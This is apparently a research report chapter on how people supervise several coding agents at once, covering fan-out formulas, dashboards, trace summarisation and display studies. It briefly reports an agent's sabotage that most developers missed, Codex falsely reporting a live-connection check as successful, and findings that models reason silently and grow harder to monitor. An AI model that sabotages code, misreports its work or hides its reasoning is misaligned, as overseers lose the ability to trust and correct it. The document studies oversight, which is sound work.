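When an agent works for several minutes without needing help, the person who started it can start another. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who run agents in parallel, usually to avoid sitting and waiting. But each agent adds another trace to follow, and a person can read only one at a time. Roboticists faced the same problem more than 20 years ago and worked out a rough formula for how many machines one person can run.

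### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number fan-out. It depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to get it going again. Each robot takes up a share IT / (NT + IT) of the person's time, so the number of robots that would fill all of it is:

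FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

If an agent works for 45 seconds, the median turn length that Anthropic measured, and then needs 45 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 2, because the person can serve one agent while the other works. Adding a third agent would create a queue without increasing the number of completed turns, since the person would still finish one interaction every 45 seconds. In practice, an extra machine can also do harm. *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013) describes gains that shrink as one person supervises more vehicles and eventually turn into losses.

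In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested a close variant of the formula on groups of eight people, who raced to steer 18 simulated robots through mazes. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, others bounced off and kept going, and the most capable planned routes around nearby obstacles. On average, people kept 1.46 of the simple robots moving at once, 2.94 of the bouncing ones and 5.11 of the planners. The figure for the planners rose to 9.09 in mazes with fewer obstacles. It fell from 5.11 to 3.97 when a smaller screen forced people to scroll. To motivate people, the researchers introduced races with cash prizes, because paid volunteers in earlier trials often kept fewer robots going than they could have.

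When the bouncing robots moved five times as fast, they reached their next obstacle sooner, and the fan-out, or the number people kept moving, fell from 4.44 to 1.62. Faster agents should lower fan-out too. At the highest speed OpenAI has announced, the average request in the logs of Zhu and colleagues would take about 2.6 minutes instead of 4.3. If each request then needed 90 seconds of attention, fan-out would fall from 3.9 to 2.7. The person might still get more done, since each agent would finish sooner, but would have to switch between agents more often.

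### Waiting, and not noticing

The basic formula assumes that the person turns to each machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two delays. A drone may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one (WQ), or it may wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise that it needs anything (WS):

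FO = NT / (IT + WQ + WS) + 1

An experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience, measured these delays. In two half-hour sessions, each person supervised four simulated drones on missions to attack a series of targets. The drones flew themselves, but the operator had to change the drones' plans when something unexpected happened.

| Source of delay | Mean time |
|---|---|
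| The operator worked out a solution and sent it | 81.5 seconds |
| The drone waited behind another drone | 35.0 seconds |
| The drone needed attention and the operator did not realise it | 263.7 seconds |

Failing to notice thus added more than twice as much time as the other two delays together. Including the delays lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The drop was 36% with the most automated display, which armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. People whose display recommended changes to the schedule became absorbed in perfecting it and lost awareness of the drones. Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are uncertain.

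The corrected formula is a rule of thumb. It in effect penalises arrangements that leave machines idle, even though a drone waiting unnoticed does not take up the operator's time the way interaction does. The formula may still be too generous. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimate how many robots people manage. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. The larger the gap between the two, the further actual fan-out falls below what the robot's abilities would allow.

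The next table applies both versions of the formula to coding agents. The interaction times and the 30 seconds of waiting per turn are assumptions. The last column uses a turn of 4.3 minutes instead of 45 seconds, which is the mean length of a request in Zhu and colleagues' logs.

| Interaction time | 45-second turn, no waiting | 45-second turn, 30 seconds' waiting | 4.3-minute turn, 30 seconds' waiting |
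|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| 45 seconds | 2.0 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 90 seconds | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 minutes | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The choice between median and mean makes a large difference because a few turns are very long. The mean is probably the better guide because the formula concerns total time and people start a second agent mainly when the first will take a while. When turns are short, waiting matters most if interactions are short too. A 30-second wait halves the fan-out of someone who needs only 15 seconds per turn but hardly affects someone who needs ten minutes.

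### Limits from the control room

Operators of refineries and power stations also divide their attention among many machines, and their industry has published limits on how often alarms should interrupt them. Under guidance from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, an average of less than one alarm in ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, two is manageable, and more than ten is very likely to be unacceptable. The American alarm standard ISA-18.2 sets similar targets and defines more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood.

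These limits come mainly from experience in control rooms and from estimates of how long an operator needs to notice an alarm, diagnose it and respond. They aren't rates at which people began to fail in experiments.

Three agents that each stop every five minutes would interrupt a person six times in ten minutes, three times the rate considered manageable in the British guidance. The comparison is loose, because an alarm requires a response within a limited time, whereas a coding agent that has finished its turn can usually wait. Plant operators also have other work between alarms, while someone running several agents may do little except answer them. The guidance's principle that alarms should be reserved for situations requiring action applies better to agents than its numbers do. By that standard, a notice that an agent has finished a routine step should not interrupt anyone. Foster (2026),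 in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, similarly treats overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention, whereas earlier computing focused on giving commands.

### What it costs to switch

Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and giving the instruction. They suspect that understanding the situation limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots become, because the person has to do it again after every switch between robots.

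Psychologists use the term "resumption lag" for the delay between returning to an interrupted task and taking the next action on it. In laboratory tasks it typically lasts a few seconds, and longer or more demanding interruptions tend to lengthen it. Someone returning to an agent may need much longer, because the agent has kept working in the meantime. Cummings and Mitchell recognised this reorientation as a separate source of delay but could not measure it, because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when the operator understood what was happening to it.

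Suppose a developer watches the agent in the invented sales-report example until step 9, answers a question from a second agent that is redesigning the shop's newsletter form, and returns about a minute later at step 17. In the developer's event model, the first agent has found the cause and is about to repair the daily report. Since then, that agent has finished the repair, discovered that the weekly report fails, and begun a wider change. The developer has to replace the old model with one that fits step 17, after spending a minute building a different model for the newsletter form.

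Parallel agents may have nothing in common except the look of their terminals, whereas films that cut between two strands of action usually join them into one story. One developer told Long and colleagues that after concentrating on one window, they could not remember, or even find, the original instructions in another.

Better labels can make it faster to switch between agents. Snijder (2026), in *Week 37*, describes running six coding agents at once and losing track of what they were all for. Some were editing files in the same folder, and he could no longer tell which agent had done what. He now runs at most two, each in its own folder and with its own name and colour. By his estimate, the names and colours cut the time to find the right session from half a minute to one second. They don't help with remembering why an agent is editing a particular file.

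Software can also choose which agent a person attends to next, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that the person may then take longer to understand the situation, because they don't know why the software chose that agent. A poor selection rule can also waste the person's attention. If the software always selects the robot making the least progress, it will keep sending the person back to one with a broken wheel.

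### The ParallelPilot studies

Long and colleagues have examined the problem most directly for coding agents. In June 2026, they interviewed 14 developers from their own organisation, half of them doctoral interns. The developers estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time with several agents and 49% with one. Most ran two to four sessions at once, most commonly three. The most a developer had ever run at once was usually between three and eight, though one had used 20 cloud sessions for small, separate problems.

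All 14 participants found supervising several agents at once demanding. Most gave the agents tasks with no files in common, and half kept written notes on the decisions made in each session. Ten arranged their screens so they could see every session at a glance. They still missed signals, most often questions and errors, which needed an immediate response. Some found that an agent had been waiting for an answer while they worked elsewhere.

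The researchers then built a tool called ParallelPilot. Its planning page shows which tasks depend on each other or change the same file, and suggests an order for the tasks. A logger summarises each session. A dashboard shows a card for every task, with a one-line summary and a colour that shows whether the task is running, finished or needs attention. The dashboard also gives access to the agent's terminal.

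In August 2026, 16 other developers tried ParallelPilot. Each worked on two small applications, one with ParallelPilot and one with ordinary tools. In each, they had 20 minutes to complete six tickets (short written requests for changes). All had run agents in parallel before, but 15 considered themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at it.

| Measure | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
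| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "Tracking every agent took mental effort" | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions succeeded in redirecting the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

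The last five rows are average ratings from 1 to 7. Throughput rose by 63%, and people felt much better at noticing which agent needed them. Their sense of what each agent was working on improved less than half as much, and that improvement narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The changes in perceived control and successful intervention were also not significant.

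Some participants suspected that the dashboard had weakened their grasp of the details. With ordinary tools, they had to work out what an agent was doing each time they returned to it, and two said this effort reinforced their memory. Another described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". Rebuilding an event model takes time, but it may also be how people keep track of a run.

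The trial's main limitation is that it did not require code review. The researchers checked only that each completed ticket corresponded to a change in the code, and did not measure how well people understood the changes or detected errors in them. The 63% is therefore a gain in finished tickets, some of which may have contained silent defects. It may also understate the gain in speed, because people who finished all six tickets early had nothing more to do. The trial tested the whole tool at once, so the planning page may have contributed as much to the gain as the dashboard.

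### The formula and the observed numbers

The observed numbers fall within the range the formula predicts. With 4.3-minute turns, 90 seconds of interaction and 30 seconds of waiting, the table gives 3.2 agents, close to the three sessions most common in the interviews. Most people ran fewer in Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, which tracked Claude Code users for 30 days and found that 84% never had more than two agents running at once, while 4.7% reached four or more.

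This agreement is weak evidence for the formula, because other plausible interaction times would give anywhere from one to seven agents. The counts also show how many agents people chose to run, and some people could probably have managed more. The trial had only six tickets per application, and some had to wait for others, so there was little use for many agents.

The formula is more informative about the change between the two conditions. If the peak numbers roughly reflect fan-out, a rise from 2.31 to 3.25 means that interaction and waiting time per turn fell by about 42%, whatever the length of the turns. That would fit a dashboard that immediately shows people where to go. But this is an inference, since Long and colleagues did not measure interaction or waiting time, and better planning could have produced the same rise by giving people more tasks that could run in parallel.

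### An agent that needs no help can still be wrong

ParallelPilot directs attention to agents that have finished, asked a question, hit an error or stopped making progress. An agent that confidently does the wrong thing shows none of these signs until it finishes, and then it looks like any other finished agent. In the invented repair, the card would be blue at step 9, when the agent misreads the setting, and green at step 24. *Long-running coding agents* (Hall, 2026) makes the same point about a program for viewing many sessions. The program helps Hall find an agent that is blocked on a question, but it doesn't help him decide whether the agent should still be working on that question.

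Olsen and Goodrich saw this problem in robots. A robot can approach its target quickly while driving into a dead end, so its current speed makes it look more effective than it is. For the same reason, an agent's turn can be much longer than its true neglect time. The invented repair runs for 173 seconds without asking for help, but its work stops being acceptable at step 9, after about 65 seconds. With 90 seconds of interaction per turn and no waiting, fan-out is 2.9 when calculated from the visible turn, but only 1.7 when calculated from the true neglect time.

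Software can detect that an agent needs help and show this in a status people can read at a glance, but judging the agent's work takes evidence about the task, which no status contains. A dashboard may even discourage people from looking for that evidence. One participant in the trial noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" and was less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely. When Long and colleagues asked the 16 participants which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose their ordinary tools.

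People may accept an agent's harmful work even when they are warned about it. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect a coding agent's sabotage. When a monitoring program explicitly warned people, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

Careful checking would also reduce the number of agents one person can keep busy. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, tasks in which people resolved a silent defect took almost 11 minutes on average, including the agent's own work. If every 4.3-minute turn needed ten minutes of attention, one person could keep only about 1.4 agents busy, even without any waiting. Someone running three or four agents on such work is probably leaving much of it unchecked.

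## How a long trajectory is divided and summarised

Someone who runs three or four agents will mostly read summaries of the agents' work. To produce a summary, software divides the trajectory into segments and then chooses what to keep from each one. Badly placed divisions make a run hard to follow, and even with good divisions, the summary can omit a line that would have revealed an error.

### Cutting at fixed intervals or at changes in behaviour

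The simplest method divides the trajectory after a fixed number of steps. *ReInAgent* (Jia, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone-operating agent that condenses its history after every four actions. The summary is for the agent's own language model, which may overlook important details in a long history, but a display for people could use the same rule. The rule requires no judgement about where to divide the trajectory and produces summaries at a predictable pace.

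In the invented repair of the sales report, this rule would cut after steps 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. Three of these cuts fall at the end of a fine unit in the division suggested earlier, but none falls at the end of a coarse unit. The cut after step 12 would also put an edit and the test that confirms it in different summaries.

Another approach looks for changes in what the agent is doing. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AgentLens*, developed an early version for a simulated town of 25 characters, each controlled by a language model. It works in three stages:

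1. A separate language model writes a short description of what a character is doing at each moment.
2. Another model turns each description into a list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
3. Two neighbouring windows slide along the sequence of embeddings. The program cuts where the contents of the two windows differ most.

To measure the difference, the program first calculates a cost for any stretch of *n* descriptions. With the similarity measure Lu and colleagues chose, identical descriptions have a similarity of 1, and the cost simplifies to:

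cost = n × (1 − average similarity)

The average covers every pairing of descriptions in the stretch, including each description with itself. The case for cutting between the windows is then:

d = cost of both windows together − cost of the left window − cost of the right window

Suppose each window holds two identical descriptions, and descriptions from different windows have a similarity of 0.2. Each window has a cost of 0. The four descriptions together have an average similarity of 0.6, so their cost is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, and *d* is also 1.6. If descriptions from different windows had a similarity of 0.9, *d* would be only 0.2. The program cuts at the peaks of *d*.

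Lu and colleagues tried this on the morning of a character who was a writer. The program divided 4,000 moments into five segments, including "sleep and plan" and "dedicated writing". When they ran it again on the writing segment alone, it found five smaller ones, such as "gather ideas" and "brainstorm". The method can therefore produce both coarse and fine units, as people do.

However, the description and the purpose of a step do not always change together. The method might miss the boundary between steps 13 and 14 of the invented trace, because both steps run tests and would have similar descriptions.

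### Cutting where the agent's task changes

Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPProf*, ask a language model to look for changes of purpose directly. They assume that each task occupies an unbroken stretch of the trajectory and consists of smaller tasks that do too. The model reads the prompts, commands and shortened outputs, then follows a recursive procedure:

1. Treat the whole run as one segment.
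2. Find the points within the segment where the agent's responsibility changes, meaning the piece of work it is doing.
3. Cut there, and give each new segment a name of one to three words that starts with a verb.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 inside each new segment, stopping when a segment reads as one coherent piece of work.

The model writes a mark only where the work changes, and each unmarked step takes the previous mark. In one example, an agent sets up a server for program code. Step 1 is marked "deploy git server", step 4 begins the smaller task "diagnose SSH access" (SSH is a way of logging in to a remote computer), and step 15 begins "verify web endpoint". Steps 5 to 14 are therefore part of "diagnose SSH access".

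Zheng and colleagues designed the program mainly to show where agents spend their effort, and it can combine several runs because they share names. In three failed attempts at one such server task, diagnosing the login problem took up 21% of the operations but 46% of the tokens. The agents kept trying variants of the same approach instead of fixing the underlying problem. Someone using the three separate records would have had to read 489 operations to notice this.

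### How closely the cuts match people's

Zheng and colleagues compared several methods with 2,948 stages that people had marked in 405 coding trajectories. They used two scores, both from 0 to 1. The first, B³ F1, measures whether the same steps end up together. For each step, precision is the share of its segment that belongs to the same human stage, and recall is the share of that human stage that the segment contains. The program averages each over all steps and then combines them as:

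F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Boundary F1 applies the same formula to the cuts themselves and counts only exact matches, so a cut one step late earns nothing.

| Method | B³ F1 | Boundary F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting recursively | 0.764 | 0.480 |
| Best statistical method, without a language model | 0.663 | 0.266 |
| Small language model, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.650 | 0.257 |
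| Grouping by type of action | 0.541 | – |

The best language model groups steps much as people do but often puts the boundaries in different places. Most of its errors came from dividing trajectories too finely. It made about 11 marks per trajectory, while people marked about seven stages.

Extra cuts lower both scores, even when the cuts make sense. If a person divided the invented trace into its three coarse units and a program divided it into the nine fine ones, the program would score 0.52 for grouping and 0.40 for boundaries, even though every fine unit fits inside a coarse one. The highest score a program could reasonably reach is also unclear, because people who divide the same film agree only moderately with each other.

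The right level of detail also varies between tasks. On recordings of computer use, the same instruction produced larger segments than people had marked, and agreement fell to 0.448, while a statistical method reached 0.786. A display should therefore let readers choose between coarse and fine segments.

Codex divided all 405 trajectories this way in 37 minutes, with up to four copies working at once, so each trajectory took at most 22 seconds on average. That is fast enough for reviewing a finished run, but during a live run the output could be several steps behind the agent.

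### Keeping the boundaries

The oldest evidence about what a summary should keep comes from film. Schwan and Garsoffky (2003), in *The cognitive representation of filmic event summaries*, summarised two filmed activities by keeping either the boundaries between events or the middles of events. Viewers found the boundary summaries more structured than the others and recalled them more coherently and comprehensively. They recalled about as much from the boundary summaries as from the full films.

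This makes boundaries a good default for a summary meant to help people follow a run. But Schwan and Garsoffky found only moderate overlap in the event steps viewers recalled after boundary summaries, so people can remember similar amounts without remembering the same things. Their study tested recall and did not test whether viewers noticed a mistake in the activity.

In a video of an activity, the end of an event often shows its result, such as a neatly folded shirt. But the last step of a segment in a trace may show only that a command finished or that the agent drew a conclusion, and the reader would need the earlier steps to judge it.

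Choosing steps also doesn't shorten a trace enough by itself. Suppose a summary of the invented 24-step run keeps the first and last steps and the steps on either side of its two coarse boundaries. At the typical length estimated earlier, the full text of these six steps would still be about 4,300 words and take 18 minutes to read, although the run lasts only three minutes. Software has to shorten the text of each step as well, which creates another chance to drop an important detail.

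### Keeping the choices that matter most

Little may happen at a segment's boundaries even when a decision in the middle determines how the whole run turns out. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) tried to find such decisions for agents that had learned to play Ms. Pac-Man, a computer game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts.

An agent of this kind has a Q-value for each action in each situation, or state. This is its estimate of the total future reward if it takes that action and then plays as usual. Amir and Amir defined the importance of a state *s* as the difference between its best and worst actions *a*:

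I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If a ghost is close and the agent expects 900 points from turning left and 100 from turning right, the importance of that state is the difference, 800. In an empty corridor where the agent expects 500 points from one direction and 480 from the other, the importance is 20.

The program then builds a summary of fixed length:

1. It plays 50 games and calculates the importance of each state.
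2. It saves a clip of 40 states around an important one, with ten of them after it, so that viewers see what led to the decision and what followed.
3. It keeps up to five clips. When it finds a more important state, it replaces the least important clip.
4. After choosing a state, it skips the next 50, so that the clips don't overlap.

A second version compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary. It replaces that state's clip only if the new state is more important, so the summary doesn't fill up with near-identical clips.

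Amir and Amir tested the first version on 40 people, who watched summaries of two agents and chose which one they wanted to play for them, earning ten cents if they chose the better agent. The odds of choosing correctly were 2.4 times as high with these summaries as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with the first five clips. The first clips were most misleading when the two agents differed most, apparently because the better agent seemed to take more risks early on. This suggests that someone who watches only the start of a run may get an inaccurate impression of how the agent works.

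In a second experiment with 48 people, the more varied summaries helped further when the agents were hardest to tell apart. People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In one comparison in the first experiment, they chose better with the importance summaries than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

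The task was also easier than monitoring, because people judged which agent played better overall and did not have to find a particular mistake. Amitai and Amir (2022) later found in *I Don't Think So* that such summaries were limited even for comparing agents.

The formula is hard to apply to today's agents for two reasons. A language model normally has no Q-values, so something else would have to estimate how each choice affects the outcome. Coding agents can also do almost anything at any step, including deleting the whole project, so the worst possible action is always terrible and every step looks important. Amir and Amir recognise that their measure works poorly when there are many possible actions. A version for coding agents would need to compare only actions the agent might plausibly take.

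A more serious problem is that the formula depends on the agent's own estimates. Amir and Amir note that a poor agent may not recognise which states are important. Even a capable agent has the same difficulty if it holds a false belief.

### Keeping choices the user never saw

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) selects decisions by whether the user needs to check them. It looks for choices the user never saw that affect the user's goals or the meaning of the result. For example, dropping incomplete records from an analysis may be reasonable, but it changes which people the analysis describes.

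Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, tests whether a language model can find such choices and point to the evidence. It has three parts, each with 100 cases:

- In SpecGAP, the program follows rules that the written requirements no longer mention, because the researchers deleted them. The model has to find the missing rules.
- In SilentSwap, the researchers made five changes to each program that contradict its documentation but still pass the existing tests. The model has to find and explain the changes.
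- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The model sees only the record before the objection and has to identify the decision.

FeedbackTrace comes closest to summarising a trace. Eight models read either the raw record or a version that Sun and colleagues' software had organised. The software gives each piece of the record an identifier and groups the pieces into what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded. It then groups these activities by task, keeping them in order. The labelling and grouping follow fixed rules, so only the final judgement depends on a language model.

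The models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for naming the decision the user had objected to when given the raw records, and between 0.28 and 0.52 when given the organised ones. They cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the raw records and 37% to 61% of the organised ones. The evidence was harder to find in longer records. For three of the models, that share fell on average from 67% in the shortest third of the raw records to 42% in the longest third.

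Scores on SilentSwap varied more between models. With organised material, scores for explaining what the changes did ranged from about 0.16 to 0.73. Two other language models assigned these scores and those for naming the decision in FeedbackTrace.

Users also need a summary that doesn't flag harmless choices. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues mixed 50 FeedbackTrace cases that needed the user's attention with 50 that did not. The last column of the table shows sensitivity (d′), calculated from their results.

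| Model | Record | Cases correctly flagged | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw | 90% | 88% | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Organised | 94% | 84% | 0.56 |
| Kimi K3 | Raw | 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | Organised | 58% | 30% | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw | 46% | 36% | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 | Organised | 54% | 16% | 1.09 |

With raw records, all three models could barely tell the two kinds of case apart. GPT-5.6 Luna found most important cases only because it flagged nearly everything. Organising the records helped every model, but even GLM-5.3 missed almost half the important cases. These were not the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

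Better retrieval alone would not solve this. Sun and colleagues examined the cases in FeedbackTrace where three models were given organised records but failed to identify the decision, and found that the models had the complete evidence every time.

### Three rules applied to the invented trace

The next table applies these three rules to the 24-step repair. The mistake is the assumption about UTC at step 9, and the best clue against it is the mention of checkout.py at step 7.

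| What the summary keeps | Steps kept | Assumption at step 9 | Clue at step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on either side of each coarse boundary | 9, 10, 13, 14 | Kept | Lost |
| States where the agent's own estimates differ most between actions | Probably 14–15, 16–17 and 21–22 | Lost | Lost |
| Consequential choices the user never saw, with evidence | 7, 9, 10 | Kept, if the model recognises it as a choice | Kept |

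The boundary rule keeps step 9 only because the agent happens to start editing right after it. If the agent had read one more file first, step 9 would have fallen inside the segment and the summary would have omitted it. Even with step 9 in the summary, a reader sees a confident statement and nothing that contradicts it.

The importance rule fails because the agent's estimates don't account for the risk it is taking. Suppose it estimates a 95% chance of success if it starts editing at once and 96% if it first opens checkout.py. The difference between these estimates gives the state an importance of 0.01. Someone who knows that the checkout code writes Berlin time would put the chances at 0% and 96%, which gives an importance of 0.96. The agent would assign higher importance to the state after a failed test, when it has to decide how to continue.

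Under the third rule, a good summary might read: "The agent assumed that order times are in UTC. Its only evidence is a setting for log files (step 9). It did not open checkout.py, which its search had found (step 7)." The agent's final message also mentions UTC, but only to describe what the code now does, so a reader would not learn from it that UTC was an unchecked assumption.

Of the three summaries, only this one shows the reader where to look next. It can't establish that the assumption is wrong, because the contents of checkout.py never appear in the trace. It also depends on a model identifying the choice, which the models in FeedbackTrace did at most about half the time.

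### When the error lies inside a segment

Every summary leaves things out, and a one-line error is easy to lose. In Lu and colleagues' system, the label for a segment comes from the description of its first moment. If that system treated steps 1 to 9 of the invented trace as one segment, the label would describe the test run and the one failed test but omit the assumption at the end.

Selecting the segments that took the most effort wouldn't help either. Zheng and colleagues found that failed runs of web agents spent 44.6% of their steps recovering from problems such as repeated searches, compared with 12.0% for successful runs. Effort is a useful sign that an agent is stuck. But an agent that makes a silent mistake isn't stuck, and the mistake in the invented trace took only one step.

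A segment's name can also make readers think the agent succeeded when it didn't. "Verify web endpoint" describes what the agent was trying to do, but someone reading quickly may think it confirmed that the web address was working. "Find the cause", the name given earlier to steps 1 to 9 of the invented trace, has the same problem, because the agent never found out how the shop records its times. "Look for the cause" would be more accurate.

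Zheng and colleagues measured how much worse a reader gets at finding faulty steps when it opens only selected segments. The reader was a language model, Grok 4.5, which ranked the steps in 220 records by how likely they were to be at fault. If a record had one faulty step, ranking it first scored 1 and ranking it second scored 0.5. The model averaged 0.502 when it read everything. When it saw the segment names and could open up to five segments, it averaged 0.455 and read 53% of the text. For a long record, reading less may be worth the lower score, but people might choose worse segments than the model did or stop after opening one.

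### When the summary repeats a false report

Summaries often draw on the agent's own account, which may be wrong. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, Codex had to speed up an experiment and check that it could still connect to an outside service. All four checks passed, but they used a stored response instead of making a new request to the service. Codex reported that the connection check had succeeded.

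A summary written from that report would repeat the claim. A reader who compared the two might take their agreement as confirmation, even though both had the same source.

When Codex ran the same task with added review tools, it looked up where the response had come from, corrected the claim and stated that nobody had tested the live connection. The tools require the agent to inspect code and records before approving its own result. Sun and colleagues ran each of their five examples only once with the tools and once without, so the examples illustrate the tools' effects but don't measure how often they help.

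Summarising can also make an assumption look like a fact. At step 9, the agent writes that order times are in UTC and names the setting it relied on. A shorter version might say, "Found that order times are in UTC and updated the reports." This leaves out the setting, so the reader can't see how weak the evidence was. A summary is easier to check if it links each claim to the command output or file that supports it, and uses the agent's commentary only to explain what the agent was trying to do.

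### When the trace lacks the reasoning

A summary cannot include reasoning that the agent never wrote down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found that this is becoming a bigger problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

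One of these changes is that models can solve harder problems without showing their work. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Models that can reason silently may still write their reasoning down, and the test doesn't measure how often they leave it out.

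If the agent in the invented run had not written out its reasoning, step 9 would show only that it read settings.py and found a line about log files. Step 10 would label order times as UTC without explanation. A careful reader could still connect the two steps and question the connection, but would first have to work out what the agent had assumed.

If an agent changes how a program reads order times without giving a reason, a language model summarising the run might supply a plausible one, such as "confirmed that the shop uses UTC". That would make the run easier to follow but any mistake harder to find. It would be safer for the summary to describe the change and say that the agent gave no reason.

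## Whether better trace displays help people find errors

A summary that points to the step with the error doesn't help if the reader accepts that step anyway. Several research groups built displays meant to be easier to read than a raw trace and tested them on people. The displays usually helped people answer questions faster, and were usually well liked. Only a few of the tests asked people to find errors, and the one closest to everyday review of an agent's work showed almost no gain.

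### A wrong answer about aquarium tickets

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, people used the web agent Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. They had it add a pizza to a restaurant order and list the tuna appetisers on a recipe site. They also had it work out how much a family of two adults and two small children, planning four visits a year, would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

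Among the completed attempts, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium answers were wrong. The most common problem in the aquarium task, which affected six people, was that the agent could not find the children's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six noticed, but none of the three got the right answer.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents can get a different price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three people who saw this disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. So the task was difficult partly because it had no single right answer until somebody settled such details.

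Like the mistake at step 9 of the invented sales report repair, each of these guesses filled a gap in what the agent knew and produced no error message. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several had doubts they did not follow up. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

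For the second experiment, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display gave a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with ticks beside those the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made. If the task was to find the price of a Friday train, one requirement would be that the agent had searched for Friday trains. In a comparison of museum memberships, one assumption was that the user did not want to bring guests.

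Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first experiment, judged whether the answers from finished runs were right. They could open the full trace at any time.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 seconds | 92% |
| Citation | 52% | 294 seconds | 83% |
| Specification | 65% | 542 seconds | 100% |

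The first column of percentages corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display had its own three tasks, so the specification display may have had easier tasks.

It also took people the longest. They turned to the full trace eight times with it, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One participant complained that the context was "very torn apart". That may have helped, because a reader who can't follow what happened from the summary has to look at what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest testing whether such disconnection makes people think harder.

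Participants wanted an overview of the run with the option to open any detail. On average they liked the specification display best, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they helped with checking put the ordinary full trace first.

### The controlled test

The third experiment combined these ideas in a display that kept the full trace and added a short summary and lists of requirements and assumptions. Clicking on an item scrolled to the passage and screenshot that supported it. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that this was unknown, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it.

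Twelve new people each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the answers in each set were wrong. People had about five minutes per answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The last column below gives Hedges' g with its 95% confidence interval. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

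| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people found an error | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when people accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

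The intervals are very wide. For accuracy, they range from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the time saved on finding errors may also be due to chance. Only the interval for the rise in confidence about wrong answers excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

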